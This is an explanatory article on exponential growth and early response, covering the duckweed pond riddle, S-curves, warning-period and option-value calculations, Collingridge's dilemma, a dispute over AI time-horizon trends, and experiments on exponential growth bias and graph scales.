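# Do people and institutions respond to exponential technology trends before they become visible?

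## Why exponential growth is easy to miss early on

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Money in a savings account at a fixed rate grows this way, and bacteria, epidemics and the uptake of many new technologies do so for a while. Because the percentage applies to a growing base, each period adds more than the one before, and the quantity doubles at a regular interval called the doubling time. It looks negligible for most of its history and then becomes large within a few doublings. Whether individuals, firms and governments act during the negligible phase is an old question in epidemiology and environmental policy. AI has made the question more pressing, since some measures of AI capability have doubled every few months.

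A quantity that starts at κ and grows at rate ρ per period reaches κ(1 + ρ)^t after t periods (Schonger and Sele, *Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). Its doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, which gives ten years at 7% a year and 140 years at 0.5%. The physics teacher Paul Hewitt, in *Exponential Growth and Doubling Time* (2020), uses a savings account that takes 140 years to double to show that exponential growth can be very slow. Schonger and Sele think it is potentially dangerous to believe that exponential growth is always fast. Someone who believes this will see an epidemic adding a handful of cases a day and conclude that its growth isn't exponential.

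### The pond

Suppose duckweed doubles its cover every day and fills a pond on day 60. It covers half the pond on day 59 and a quarter on day 58, but no more than about 3% (1/32) during the first 55 days and about 0.1% (1/1,024) during the first 50. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the Club of Rome's computer-modelling study of world population and industry, includes an older version in its opening chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*. In that version, a French children's riddle, a water lily takes 30 days to cover a pond. The owner decides to leave the lily alone until it covers half the pond, and so has one day left to save the pond.

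On day 55, the duckweed covers only 3% of the pond, and an owner who notices it could still badly misjudge how long the rest will take. Projecting the average growth so far gives more than four and a half years. Projecting only the last day's growth, about 1.6 percentage points, gives two months. Because the duckweed doubles daily, it will actually take five days. Researchers call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, often by treating it as closer to a straight line, "exponential growth bias", and experiments find it even among people who know about the bias.

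The arithmetic of doubling feels unnatural whatever the units. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, imagine one drop of water in an empty Olympic swimming pool, with the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. The pool is about 1.5% full after five minutes and overflows after six.

### Growth that bends

No pond has room for day 61. Real growth runs into limits, and the usual result is an S-curve: growth that starts out exponential, slows and levels off at a ceiling. Floating plants do exactly this, according to the laboratory manual chapter *Population ecology*, because in a full pond each new plant shades out an old one. (Daily doubling flatters duckweed in any case. A commentary on *Rare earth elements affect the growth and fitness of free-floating plant* gives typical growth rates of 0.15 to 0.5 per day under optimal conditions, which means a doubling every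 1.4 to 4.6 days.)

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which solves the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y,

where y′ is the speed of growth, L the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly y′ = ky, which is plain exponential growth. So the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Measurements from that part contain plenty of information about k and very little about L.

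*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case, a family of curves in which the ceiling has no effect on growth until the quantity reaches half of it. Two such curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 coincide exactly until the quantity reaches 0.5, so no number of perfect measurements up to that point can distinguish them. Real measurements are also noisy, which makes the problem worse.

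Extending an exponential trend is risky, and so is predicting that it is about to bend. Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasts from S-curves typically put the turning point too close to the present and are very uncertain about the ceiling. Oil is their main example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent world peak, but world production kept rising. They had good reason to expect a ceiling, since the amount of oil is finite, but they could not tell from the curve how high it would be or when production would reach it.

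There is now a similar dispute about AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the 228 software tasks used for this measure, on which GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes at a 50% success rate. METR interprets the growth in time horizons as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same data and proposes that the abilities of base models levelled off, while the addition of reasoning kept overall ability rising for a while. That explanation deserves to be assessed separately. How well either curve fits the data does little to settle the dispute, for the reasons Sandberg and colleagues give.

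### How much warning visibility gives

Consider someone who waits until the problem is obvious. Let V be the visibility threshold, the level at which people who do not follow the data notice the quantity or its effects, and let C be the level at which it causes serious trouble. With a doubling time of T months, the quantity multiplies by 2^(t/T) over t months. To get from V to C it has to multiply by C/V. Setting 2^(t/T) equal to C/V and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the warning period:

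t = T × log2(C/V).

In words, this is the number of doublings between V and C times the length of each. Counting in doublings is also what Kucharski recommends in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. If weekly growth has just taken an outbreak from 500 cases to 1,000, then 8,000 sounds remote, but it is three doublings away. (Participants in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* judged the time to a given level better than the level at a given time.)

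A warning period is long or short only relative to the response time, which is the time between deciding to respond and the response taking effect. Some response times are very long. In 1972, *The Nature of Exponential Growth* ruled out world population levelling off before 2000, even on the most optimistic assumption about fertility, because most of the prospective parents of 2000 had already been born.

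Suppose a quantity doubles every 4 months, outsiders notice it at 5% (V), and it causes trouble at 80% (C). C/V is 16, which is four doublings, so the warning period is 16 months. A response that takes 24 months and starts when outsiders notice the quantity will be eight months late. To be in time, it must start six doublings before the trouble, when the quantity is at 1.25%, a quarter of the level at which outsiders notice it.

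If the doubling time is 7 months and nothing else changes, the warning period becomes 28 months, and waiting until the trend is visible leaves enough time to respond, with four months to spare. The percentages are invented, but the 7-month doubling time is a real estimate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives it for the difficulty of tasks that AI models handle with 80% success, based on data for 2019–2025. The 4-month doubling time represents a faster trend. Both trends pass through 5%, so when the quantity reaches that level, only someone who has kept earlier measurements can tell which trend it is following.

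The doubling time affects the formula's result more than V and C do, because V and C are inside the logarithm. Doubling the level that a society can tolerate adds only one doubling time. In Hewitt's example, bacteria double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. If they find three more bottles, they have four times the space, but they fill it all by 12:02. *The Limits to Growth* made the same calculation for farmland and found that each doubling of yields would add about 30 years, less than the population's doubling time at the growth rates of the time.

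The same rule applies to earlier detection. In the 4-month example, lowering V from 5% to 1.25% adds eight months, which exactly covers the shortfall. But then somebody has to persuade people that 1.25% is a problem, at the stage when the data are weakest, because small uncertainties early in an epidemic grow along with it, as King and colleagues point out.

This calculation assumes that growth stays exponential all the way to C. If the quantity instead follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and the same early doubling time, the ratio of the filled part to the empty part doubles every 4 months. That ratio rises from 1/19 at the 5% level to 4 at the 80% level, a factor of 76, or about 6.25 doublings. The climb therefore takes about 25 months instead of 16, and a 24-month response begun when the trend became visible would finish just in time. Whether waiting leaves enough time can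 thus depend on the ceiling, which is the quantity hardest to estimate from early data.

The consequences of responding too late vary by case. In the Club of Rome study's simulations, delays let population and industry overshoot the level that the world could sustain. Two runs applied the same stabilising policies, one starting in 1975 and the other in 2000. During the 25-year delay, the simulated world used about as many resources as it used in the 125 years to 2100 when the policies started in 1975. These results come from a model, not from measurements of the actual world, and the model's builders called their information incomplete. The results do show how a modest delay can account for most of the damage when growth is exponential.

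### Noticing, believing and acting

People often say that society "missed" an exponential trend, which can mean that people failed to notice the trend, noticed it but did not believe it would continue, or believed it would continue but did not act on it.

Specialists can know that a trend is exponential without absorbing how fast it is accelerating. Meadows (1989), who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, quotes the biologist Thomas Lovejoy, who had known that deforestation, climate change and species loss were growing exponentially. He said that only that year had he "truly internalized" how fast the threat was accelerating. Doubt can also be reasonable. Given what Sandberg and colleagues show about ceilings, a person who sees six steady doublings may have good reason to doubt the next six.

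Even people who believe a forecast may hesitate to accept the burden of acting on it. King and colleagues observe that an epidemic may call for drastic measures across a whole population while case numbers are still low, which makes early action politically difficult however good the forecast is. An April 1974 article in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, *tomorrow a call for limited growth*, lists three delays: before people perceive the consequences of their actions, before they agree on whether those consequences are desirable, and before an effective response begins. These delays add up, and the response time defined above starts only after the decision. If a trend doubles every 4 months, it doubles three times during a year of argument.

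An early response to an exponential trend is an action that commits money, effort or other resources before the quantity reaches the visibility threshold. Beliefs, statements and correct forecasts do not count on their own. Evidence of what people noticed and believed is still useful, because it helps explain why they acted late or not at all. It also helps exclude actions that came early for unrelated reasons, such as a subsidy or luck. Waiting is sometimes a better choice than acting early.

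### What the record leaves out

Two selection problems affect every kind of evidence on this question, and they push in opposite directions.

The best-known examples of exponential growth are trends that continued, because writers seldom retell the ones that stalled. World oil consumption, as Meadows recounts, grew by 7% a year until the 1970s, doubling every ten years, and then stopped growing at that rate. A company that in 1970 had prepared for consumption to quadruple by 1990 would have wasted a great deal of money. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a curve fitted to the whole trend after the event can be very accurate, but nobody can forecast with the same confidence because the future data are missing. People in the negligible phase face all the trends at once, including those about to stall. A collection of famous surprises therefore makes waiting look more foolish than it was.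 A fair test would start from a list of trends drawn up before the outcomes were known, but few such lists exist.

Successful early action can also remove the evidence that it was needed. An owner who clears the duckweed on day 50 removes a patch that covers a thousandth of the pond. On day 60 there is nothing to see, and the neighbours may reasonably doubt that the work was necessary. The same problem arises in epidemics. King and colleagues write that timely measures can break chains of transmission and prevent exponential growth. They also write that many outbreaks never take off, because most infected people infect fewer others than average while a few infect far more. In both cases the record shows a small outbreak, and where officials acted it also shows an expensive response. Without a similar place that did nothing, it is hard to tell whether the measures stopped the outbreak or it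 would have died out anyway.

A warning signal is an observation, available before the visibility threshold, that raises the probability of a large effect later. It is a false alarm if no large effect follows, for reasons other than the response to the signal. That last condition is hard to apply. *The Nature of Exponential Growth* projected a population of around 7 billion by 2000, and the book's next chapter calculated that farmland would be desperately short by then if population growth and the land needed per person didn't change. The population was actually about 6.1 billion, and there was no shortage on that scale. Birth rates had fallen and yields had risen, partly because of deliberate programmes, some already under way in 1972, and partly because of changes that would have happened anyway. The population figures alone don't show how much of the miss was a false alarm and how much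 was a danger that people averted.

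## When early action pays and when waiting is reasonable

Whether a late response was a mistake depends on the downsides of each choice and on what people could have known at the time. A pond owner may have been right to clear duckweed rather than wait, even if the duckweed was about to die anyway.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Suppose responding to a growing threat takes 1 unit of effort today. One doubling time from now, it will be clear whether the trend continues, but a response will then take 2 units because there will be twice as much to deal with. If the trend stops, no response is needed. If p is the probability that the trend continues, acting now takes 1 unit either way, and waiting takes 2p units on average. Acting now therefore takes less effort on average only if p exceeds 0.5.

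So far, the only risk of waiting has been a higher cost. Now suppose that, if the trend continues, there is a 30% chance that it will be too late to act, and whoever waited loses 10 instead of paying 2. Waiting then costs an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 if the trend continues. Since the trend continues with probability p, the expected cost of waiting is 4.4p, and the cut-off falls to about 0.23.

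The cut-off depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, the cut-off drops to about 3%. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore disagree about whether to act because they have different guesses about the worst case, which is usually the estimate with the least evidence.

Someone who follows this rule will often act unnecessarily. Imagine a hundred such trends, each with a 25% chance of continuing. Acting on all of them costs 100. Waiting costs 110 on average, all of it from the 25 or so that continue, so acting is the better policy. But about 75 of the responses will be to threats that never arrive, and critics of regulation can list these as false alarms. One unnecessary response is weak evidence that the decision was unsound. Judging the decision fairly requires knowing the probability at the time, which people seldom write down.

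### Option value

Waiting is attractive in this example only because it brings information. Economists call the value of keeping a decision open until more is known "option value". The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The standard case is land that its owner can develop now or later but cannot restore afterwards.

Suppose that next year the developed land will be worth 10, while the preserved land will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so a planner who compares averages develops at once. A planner who waits can develop if preservation turns out to be worth 0 and preserve if it turns out to be worth 18, for an average of 14. The option value is the difference between 14 and 10, which is 4. Developing now makes sense only if the extra year of use brings in more than that.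 In general, the option value is the average payoff from choosing after the outcome is known minus the highest average payoff from choosing beforehand, and it is never negative.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to firms. A firm that can't get its money back after building a factory may do better to wait and see where prices go, even if the factory looks profitable on average. Similarly, a telecom company can't recover what it spent laying cable if the traffic doesn't come. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the land problem and the factory problem are formally the same. He also stressed that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting.

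That condition can fail. Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whatever the decision maker does. Data on a trend often arrive that way, but people may learn whether a response works only by trying it.

When a threat is uncertain, irreversible spending is a reason to wait, while irreversible harm is a reason to act early. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which the two nearly balance. A policy costs an unrecoverable $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will settle at either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. By a conventional cost-benefit analysis, the policy is worth adopting now, for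 a net gain of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage turns out to be high is worth $87 million more. If the pollutant decays by only 1% a year, the harm is harder to undo, and adopting the policy now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

Pindyck then widens the uncertainty, so that the damage will be either $0 or $40 a ton. The average hasn't changed, but with the original decay rate the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. It grows even though the worst case is now worse, because a government that waits still adopts the policy if the damage turns out to be high, but avoids spending $2 billion if the problem turns out to be small.

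This argument assumes that the late policy would still work and still cost $2 billion, and that emissions would stay level in the meantime. An exponential trend would probably violate all three assumptions. With Pindyck's original figures, acting now is better if a ten-year delay raises the policy's cost above about $2.26 billion, an increase of only 13%. If the cost of responding grows with the problem, and the problem doubles every few years, the cost passes that threshold early in the delay.

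In the models in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), greater uncertainty always leads to greater delay, because adopting a policy commits society to a whole future path of spending, while a short delay adds only a short period of emissions. Pindyck concedes that treating all of the spending as irrecoverable may be extreme. He also describes a model by the economist Charles Kolstad. When all of the spending in that model can be recovered, the prospect of learning faster is a reason to pollute less at the start. When some of it can't, that prospect can justify either more or less pollution at the start. Whether uncertainty is a good reason to wait therefore depends on what people can undo.

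### Foreseeing an exponential and waiting because of it

When tools are improving exponentially, a person who understands the trend may choose to wait before starting a job. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues analyzed this choice in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, for astronomers with a fixed budget and a long calculation to run. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

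Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on a computer bought today. Someone who waits s months before buying gets a machine that is 2^(s/18) times as fast, and finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

s = (18/ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2/18).

The constant 18/ln 2 is about 26 months. If N is less than that, the formula gives a negative delay, and the astronomer should start at once. If N is more, delaying the start makes the calculation finish sooner. For a job of 41.2 months, the best delay is a year, and the job finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started at once. A job of 100 months should wait almost three years, and it finishes 61 months from now, including the wait.

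The astronomer at the beach has noticed the trend, believes in it and has planned around it, so an observer who measured foresight by early starts would misjudge this case. Waiting takes time but does no other harm, because the problem doesn't get harder while the computers improve.

The plan depends on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012) uses the same reasoning but adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) described Moore's law as breaking down. If the doubling time turns out to be 36 months, the astronomer who waits a year before starting the 41.2-month job will finish 3.5 months later than one who starts immediately, instead of 3.25 months earlier.

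Remedies for threats can also get cheaper over time. Suppose the later response in the worked choice costs 0.5 instead of 2. Without the risk of being too late, waiting is always right. With the 30% chance of losing 10, the cut-off only moves from 0.23 to about 0.30, because a cheaper remedy doesn't help if it comes too late.

### How little early data reveal

The worked choice relied on one more doubling to show whether the trend will continue, but in practice it shows only that the trend has continued so far. The table compares an exponential with two logistic S-curves that also start at 1. All three roughly double each period at first.

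| Period | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 7.99 | 7.94 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After four doublings the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 2%, which is smaller than the error in most real measurements. By period 15 they differ by a factor of almost 34.

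With a ceiling of L, the exponential exceeds the S-curve after t periods by a fraction (2^t − 1)/L, so the gap reaches 10% only when the quantity is at about a tenth of its ceiling. That happens between periods 6 and 7 with a ceiling of 1,000, and at about period 10 with a ceiling of 10,000. Someone whose measurements are accurate only to within 10% cannot detect the bend before then. If the trouble starts well below a tenth of the ceiling, anyone waiting to see the bend will still be waiting when it starts.

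Wrongly assuming that growth is exponential is also harmful. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated epidemics with the equation *C*′ = *rC*^*a*, where *C* is the cumulative number of cases, *r* is the growth rate and *a* is an exponent that equals 1 for exponential growth. They generated 500 outbreaks with *a* set at 0.96, just below exponential. Then they fitted an exponential model to the first three generations of infection (15 days) and used it to forecast the next three.

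The forecasts soon became inaccurate. With these settings and no random variation, an outbreak that starts from one case reaches about 217 cases by day 15 and about 18,000 by day 30. An exponential curve drawn through the start and the day-15 figure predicts about 47,000 cases for day 30, about 2.6 times as many. More data made the estimated growth rate less accurate, because the exponential model averaged over growth that was slowing. The fit also got visibly worse, so a forecaster who checked it would have had some reason to suspect the model was wrong.

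Real outbreaks vary much more than these simulations. Chowell and Viboud estimate that a was above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco and for plague in Bombay in 1905. For Ebola in West Africa, the district estimates averaged about 0.6, but ranged from near 0.1 in Kenema, Sierra Leone, to close to 1 in Margibi, Liberia. A health official who assumed exponential growth everywhere would have been about right in Margibi and far too alarmed in Kenema. Chowell and Viboud recommend models that leave the type of growth open. Forecasts from these models reflect the uncertainty better, but early in an outbreak their range may be too wide to settle whether the official should act.

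### Collingridge's dilemma

People who wait for more information about a technology can lose the chance to act. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that a technology is easiest to control at the start, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then people have built businesses and habits around the technology and will defend them.

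The option value of waiting depends on the decision maker still being able to act on what they learn by waiting. Collingridge argues that this ability declines over time. That is a reason to expect both the later cost of 2 and the 30% chance of being too late in the worked example to be higher than they appear to an outsider.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that the tension is real but finds it much less of an obstacle than its starkest versions suggest. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. The pollutants from a new engine obey the same chemistry as those from an old one, so regulators can understand the risk before they understand the engine. Commercial aviation and civilian nuclear power are harder to analyse, but they involve relatively few, technically competent operators, who can build precautions into equipment and training. The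 article counts both as successes, a judgment many opponents of nuclear power would dispute. It considers control harder when the mechanism of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI fits at least the last description.

The article also concedes that even its easier cases usually involved catching up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. Catching up counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens in the meantime. The historical record is therefore reassuring about threats that carry no equivalent of the loss of 10 in the worked choice, and much less so about the others.

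Advocates of "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy, hope to learn about a technology's possible consequences earlier by having researchers and the public explore them while it is still taking shape. Genus and Stirling are sympathetic, but they note the criticism that such exercises have stayed marginal while the important commitments are made elsewhere. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate is also irresponsible, so the case for acting early has to account for the benefits that restraint gives up.

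Collingridge proposed relying less on foresight and making later changes easy. Genus and Stirling recount that he favoured keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. He also wanted to manage entrenchment, the process by which a society comes to depend on a technology. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few huge, specialised plants.

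Suppose, in the worked example, that spending 0.2 on such a step now guarantees that a later response will not come too late. Preparing and then waiting costs 0.2 + 2p on average. That beats acting fully now if p is below 0.4, and it beats simply waiting if p is above about 0.08. If p is 25%, preparing costs 0.7, against 1 for acting now and 1.1 for waiting. But if the preparation only cuts the chance of being too late from 30% to 20%, its average cost at the same p is also 1.1, so it is no better than simply waiting.

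## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people estimate exponential growth without calculating. Most people guess too low, and when growth is fast their guesses can be too low by a factor of ten or more. It is less clear how much these errors affect decisions, because someone who needs a reliable figure, such as a pond owner deciding whether to clear duckweed today or next week, can usually calculate it or ask somebody who can.

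### The first experiments

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. One series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, which are the first five powers of e, rounded, so each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before. Someone who keeps adding the last increase, 93, gets 613 for the tenth number, but the correct value is 22,026. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar summarised the finding that people "take account of only a small proportion of the exponent". Mathematical training and experience with growth processes made no difference.

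Researchers increasingly cite the 1975 study, although Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed". One error he found is that Wagenaar and Sagaria gave 25,000 as the correct continuation of the series above, which is about 13.5% too high. This error is far too small to account for the participants' underestimates. Hamann also argues that they misspecified the growth process, and he takes the episode as a reminder that experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics too.

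Another drawback of number series is that participants aren't told the rule. The ratios between neighbouring numbers in this series are about 2.3, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, so a careful person with a calculator could defend any answer from about 19,000 to 22,000. Someone who expected growth to slow would give a lower answer without making an arithmetic mistake. Five data points can't rule out such a slowdown, for the reasons Sandberg and colleagues give. Later researchers avoided the problem by stating the growth rate and still found large underestimates, so the case for the bias no longer depends on the 1975 study.

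Wagenaar and Timmers expected people to judge exponential growth less accurately when given more data points. They suspected that people estimate a growth factor from the first few differences between successive numbers. If a quantity rises from 1 to 1,024, a person who sees only 1, 32 and 1,024 starts with an increase of 31, while a person who sees every doubling starts with 1, 2, 4 and may conclude that not much is happening. They tested this with numerical series and stated the result in the paper's title, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978). In earlier work that showed growth without numbers, they had found that extra observations made answers worse. So a person who checks a trend every day has no obvious advantage in judging it over someone who checks once a month.

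The same pair published *The pond-and-duckweed problem*, a set of three experiments, in 1979. Replacing abstract numbers with duckweed on a pond did not remove the bias. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) write in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* that these experiments showed people tend to extrapolate exponentially, but with too small an exponent.

Presenting growth as a decreasing series helped more. For example, when a population doubles, the land available per person halves, and a newspaper could report either figure. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones, whether they saw numbers or graphs. In the numerical conditions, about a quarter of participants gave answers in line with the mathematics.

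### Two models of the error

Researchers describe the error with two simple formulas, which Schonger and Sele present together. Both are "as-if" models, meaning that they predict people's answers but aren't meant to describe how people think. As before, κ is the starting quantity, ρ the growth rate per period and t the number of periods, so the correct answer is κ(1 + ρ)^t.

Wagenaar and Sagaria's model shrinks the exponent. Without a constant multiplier that they included and later researchers dropped, the believed quantity is

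κ(1 + ρ)^(βt), with β between 0 and 1.

A person with β = 1 judges the growth correctly. A person with β = 0.5 in effect believes the doubling time is twice as long as it is, and so expects on day 30 the level that will be reached on day 15.

Levy and Tasoff's model, from a 2016 paper on saving and consumption, mixes exponential with linear growth:

ακ(1 + ρ)^t + (1 − α)κ(1 + ρt), with α between 0 and 1.

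Here a person with α = 1 is right, and a person with α = 0 believes in a straight line.

On 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, Schonger and Sele questioned 227 people online, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities. They excluded students of mathematics, physics and similar subjects, and the most common fields were law, medicine and architecture. In one question, participants had to estimate how many people in a country would have caught a disease after 30 days if 974 had already caught it and the number grew by 26% a day. The median answer was 15,000, while the correct answer is 999,253.

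The true number grows by a factor of about 1,026 over the 30 days, while the median answer implies a factor of 15.4. β is the logarithm of 15.4 divided by the logarithm of 1,026, or about 0.39. Straight-line growth would give 974 × (1 + 0.26 × 30), or 8,571. The median answer is only about 0.6% of the way from that figure to the true number, so α is about 0.006.

With β at 0.39, the typical participant expected roughly as many cases on day 30 as would actually arrive on day 12. In the earlier example with a 4-month doubling time, someone making the same error would expect about 41 months of warning instead of 16, so the 24-month response would seem to leave 17 months to spare.

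The estimate of 0.39 does not hold across growth rates. Participants also answered a question about an outbreak growing by 9% a day. The correct answer was 12,923 and the median answer was 5,000, which implies a β of about 0.63 or an α of about 0.15. With those values, the β model predicts a median of about 78,000 for the faster outbreak and the α model predicts 157,000, but the actual median was 15,000. People were much further off when growth was faster, and neither model fits both medians with a single parameter value.

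The models also predict different guesses for later dates. When both are fitted to the median answer for day 30, the β model predicts a guess of about 231,000 cases for day 60, and the α model predicts about 6.7 million. The true figure would be about a billion if nothing slowed the disease. Under the β model, people's guesses fall further behind the true figure with every doubling, while under the α model they eventually lag by a roughly constant number of doublings. Researchers can't distinguish between the models by asking people about only one date.

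### Growth rates and doubling times

Half of Schonger and Sele's participants saw the same growth rates expressed as doubling times. A rate of 26% a day became a doubling of cases every 3 days, and 9% a day became a doubling every 8 days. The table gives the median answers, with the share of participants whose answers were too low in brackets.

| Question | Correct answer | Median, growth rate stated | Median, doubling time stated |
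|---|---|---|---|
| Slower outbreak (9% a day, or 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Faster outbreak (26% a day, or 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the faster outbreak to the slower rate | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |

Participants' estimates were much more accurate when they were given doubling times instead of growth rates. For the faster outbreak, the median estimate was 17 times as high, and the implied β rose from 0.39 to about 0.80. This is probably because a doubling time lets people solve the problem by counting. Thirty days contain ten doublings, and the median of 256,000 is 1,000 doubled eight times, so some participants may have used the right method but lost count. Schonger and Sele suggest that people who are given a growth rate should convert it to a doubling time themselves.

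The last row of the table is the most relevant to early action. Participants estimated how many infections would be prevented over 30 days if measures such as hand-washing and distancing slowed the outbreak's growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer was nearly all of them, but the median participant who worked with growth rates gave less than 1% of the true number. Someone who underestimates the benefit this much is unlikely to think an early response is worthwhile.

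The bias in the two growth questions doesn't fully explain these answers. Schonger and Sele compared each participant's estimate of the cases avoided with the difference between their estimates for the two outbreaks. Among people who saw the question about the measures first, the estimate was typically about 37% of that difference if they worked with growth rates, and 14% if they worked with doubling times. Among people who had already estimated both outbreaks, the figures were 69% and 81%. First estimating the cases with and without the measures seems to remove much of this additional error.

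These experiments all measure intuition. Schonger and Sele asked participants not to use calculators and paid everyone 10 Swiss francs regardless of their answers. A health ministry would use a spreadsheet, which can calculate exponential growth correctly. But someone has to see a reason to do the calculation, and a person who expects 15,000 cases may not see one.

### Knowing about the bias

At the end of the experiment, Schonger and Sele showed participants the question about the faster outbreak again and asked how most of the others had answered it. The others' answers were too low or far too low, according to 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group. They were right, but most of them had made the same mistake. Schonger and Sele compare the bias to an optical illusion, which doesn't go away when a person recognises it.

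People overestimate their own ability to predict exponential growth, according to both *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) and *Misperception of exponential growth: Are people aware of their errors?* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019). *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) reports from this literature that people who notice their errors blame poor mental arithmetic, when in fact they don't understand the process. The people who understand exponential growth least, and consistently apply linear thinking, are especially confident in their forecasts.

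This weakens the argument that calculators make the bias harmless, because a person who feels sure the answer is roughly 15,000 won't check it.

Expertise offers limited protection against misjudging exponential growth. Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) studied judgments of economic growth in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at two universities in Vilnius that compared computer science students with foreign language students. The computer science students rated their mathematical ability more highly, found the questions about exponential growth easier and felt more confident in their answers, but before any teaching their answers were not significantly better.

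### Graphs and logarithmic scales

Most people encounter exponential growth on a graph. On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and an exponential curve looks almost flat for a long time before it rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. People are good at extending straight lines, so a logarithmic scale might be an easy way to correct the bias.

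Hutzler and colleagues tested this in April 2020 with 122 volunteers, who signed up through social media. Each volunteer saw graphs of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and had two minutes per graph to estimate the number of cases on day 30. The five epidemics grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day and reached between 2,000 and 10,000 cases. Their growth slowed a little over time, as it had in the real pandemic. Some graphs had a linear scale and some a logarithmic one. The vertical axis ended either at 1,000 cases, which suited the data, or at 10,000, as it would if the graph also had to show a country where the epidemic was further along.

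For the slowest of the five epidemics, estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to the correct figure, while estimates from linear graphs were well below it. Logarithmic graphs also led to better estimates at 34% growth. At faster growth rates, the linear graph with the tall axis led to the worst estimates, and the other three versions led to mostly similar ones. Part of the advantage of a logarithmic scale is therefore that it can show large and small numbers clearly on the same graph. Hutzler and colleagues give the example of Britain and Italy in early 2020. Britain's curve looks flat on a linear graph tall enough for Italy's, but the two curves have similar slopes on a logarithmic graph.

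Logarithmic scales have drawbacks of their own. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed 99 students a graph of invented daily case numbers for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland (they later dropped four who had finished too quickly). Half of the students saw a linear scale and half a logarithmic one. The first three questions were about what the graph showed, and the logarithmic scale made them much harder:

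| Task | Correct with linear scale | Correct with logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read off one day's cases in Spain | 86% | 42% |
| Say when Spain's cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country the Czech Republic will follow | 60% | 96% |

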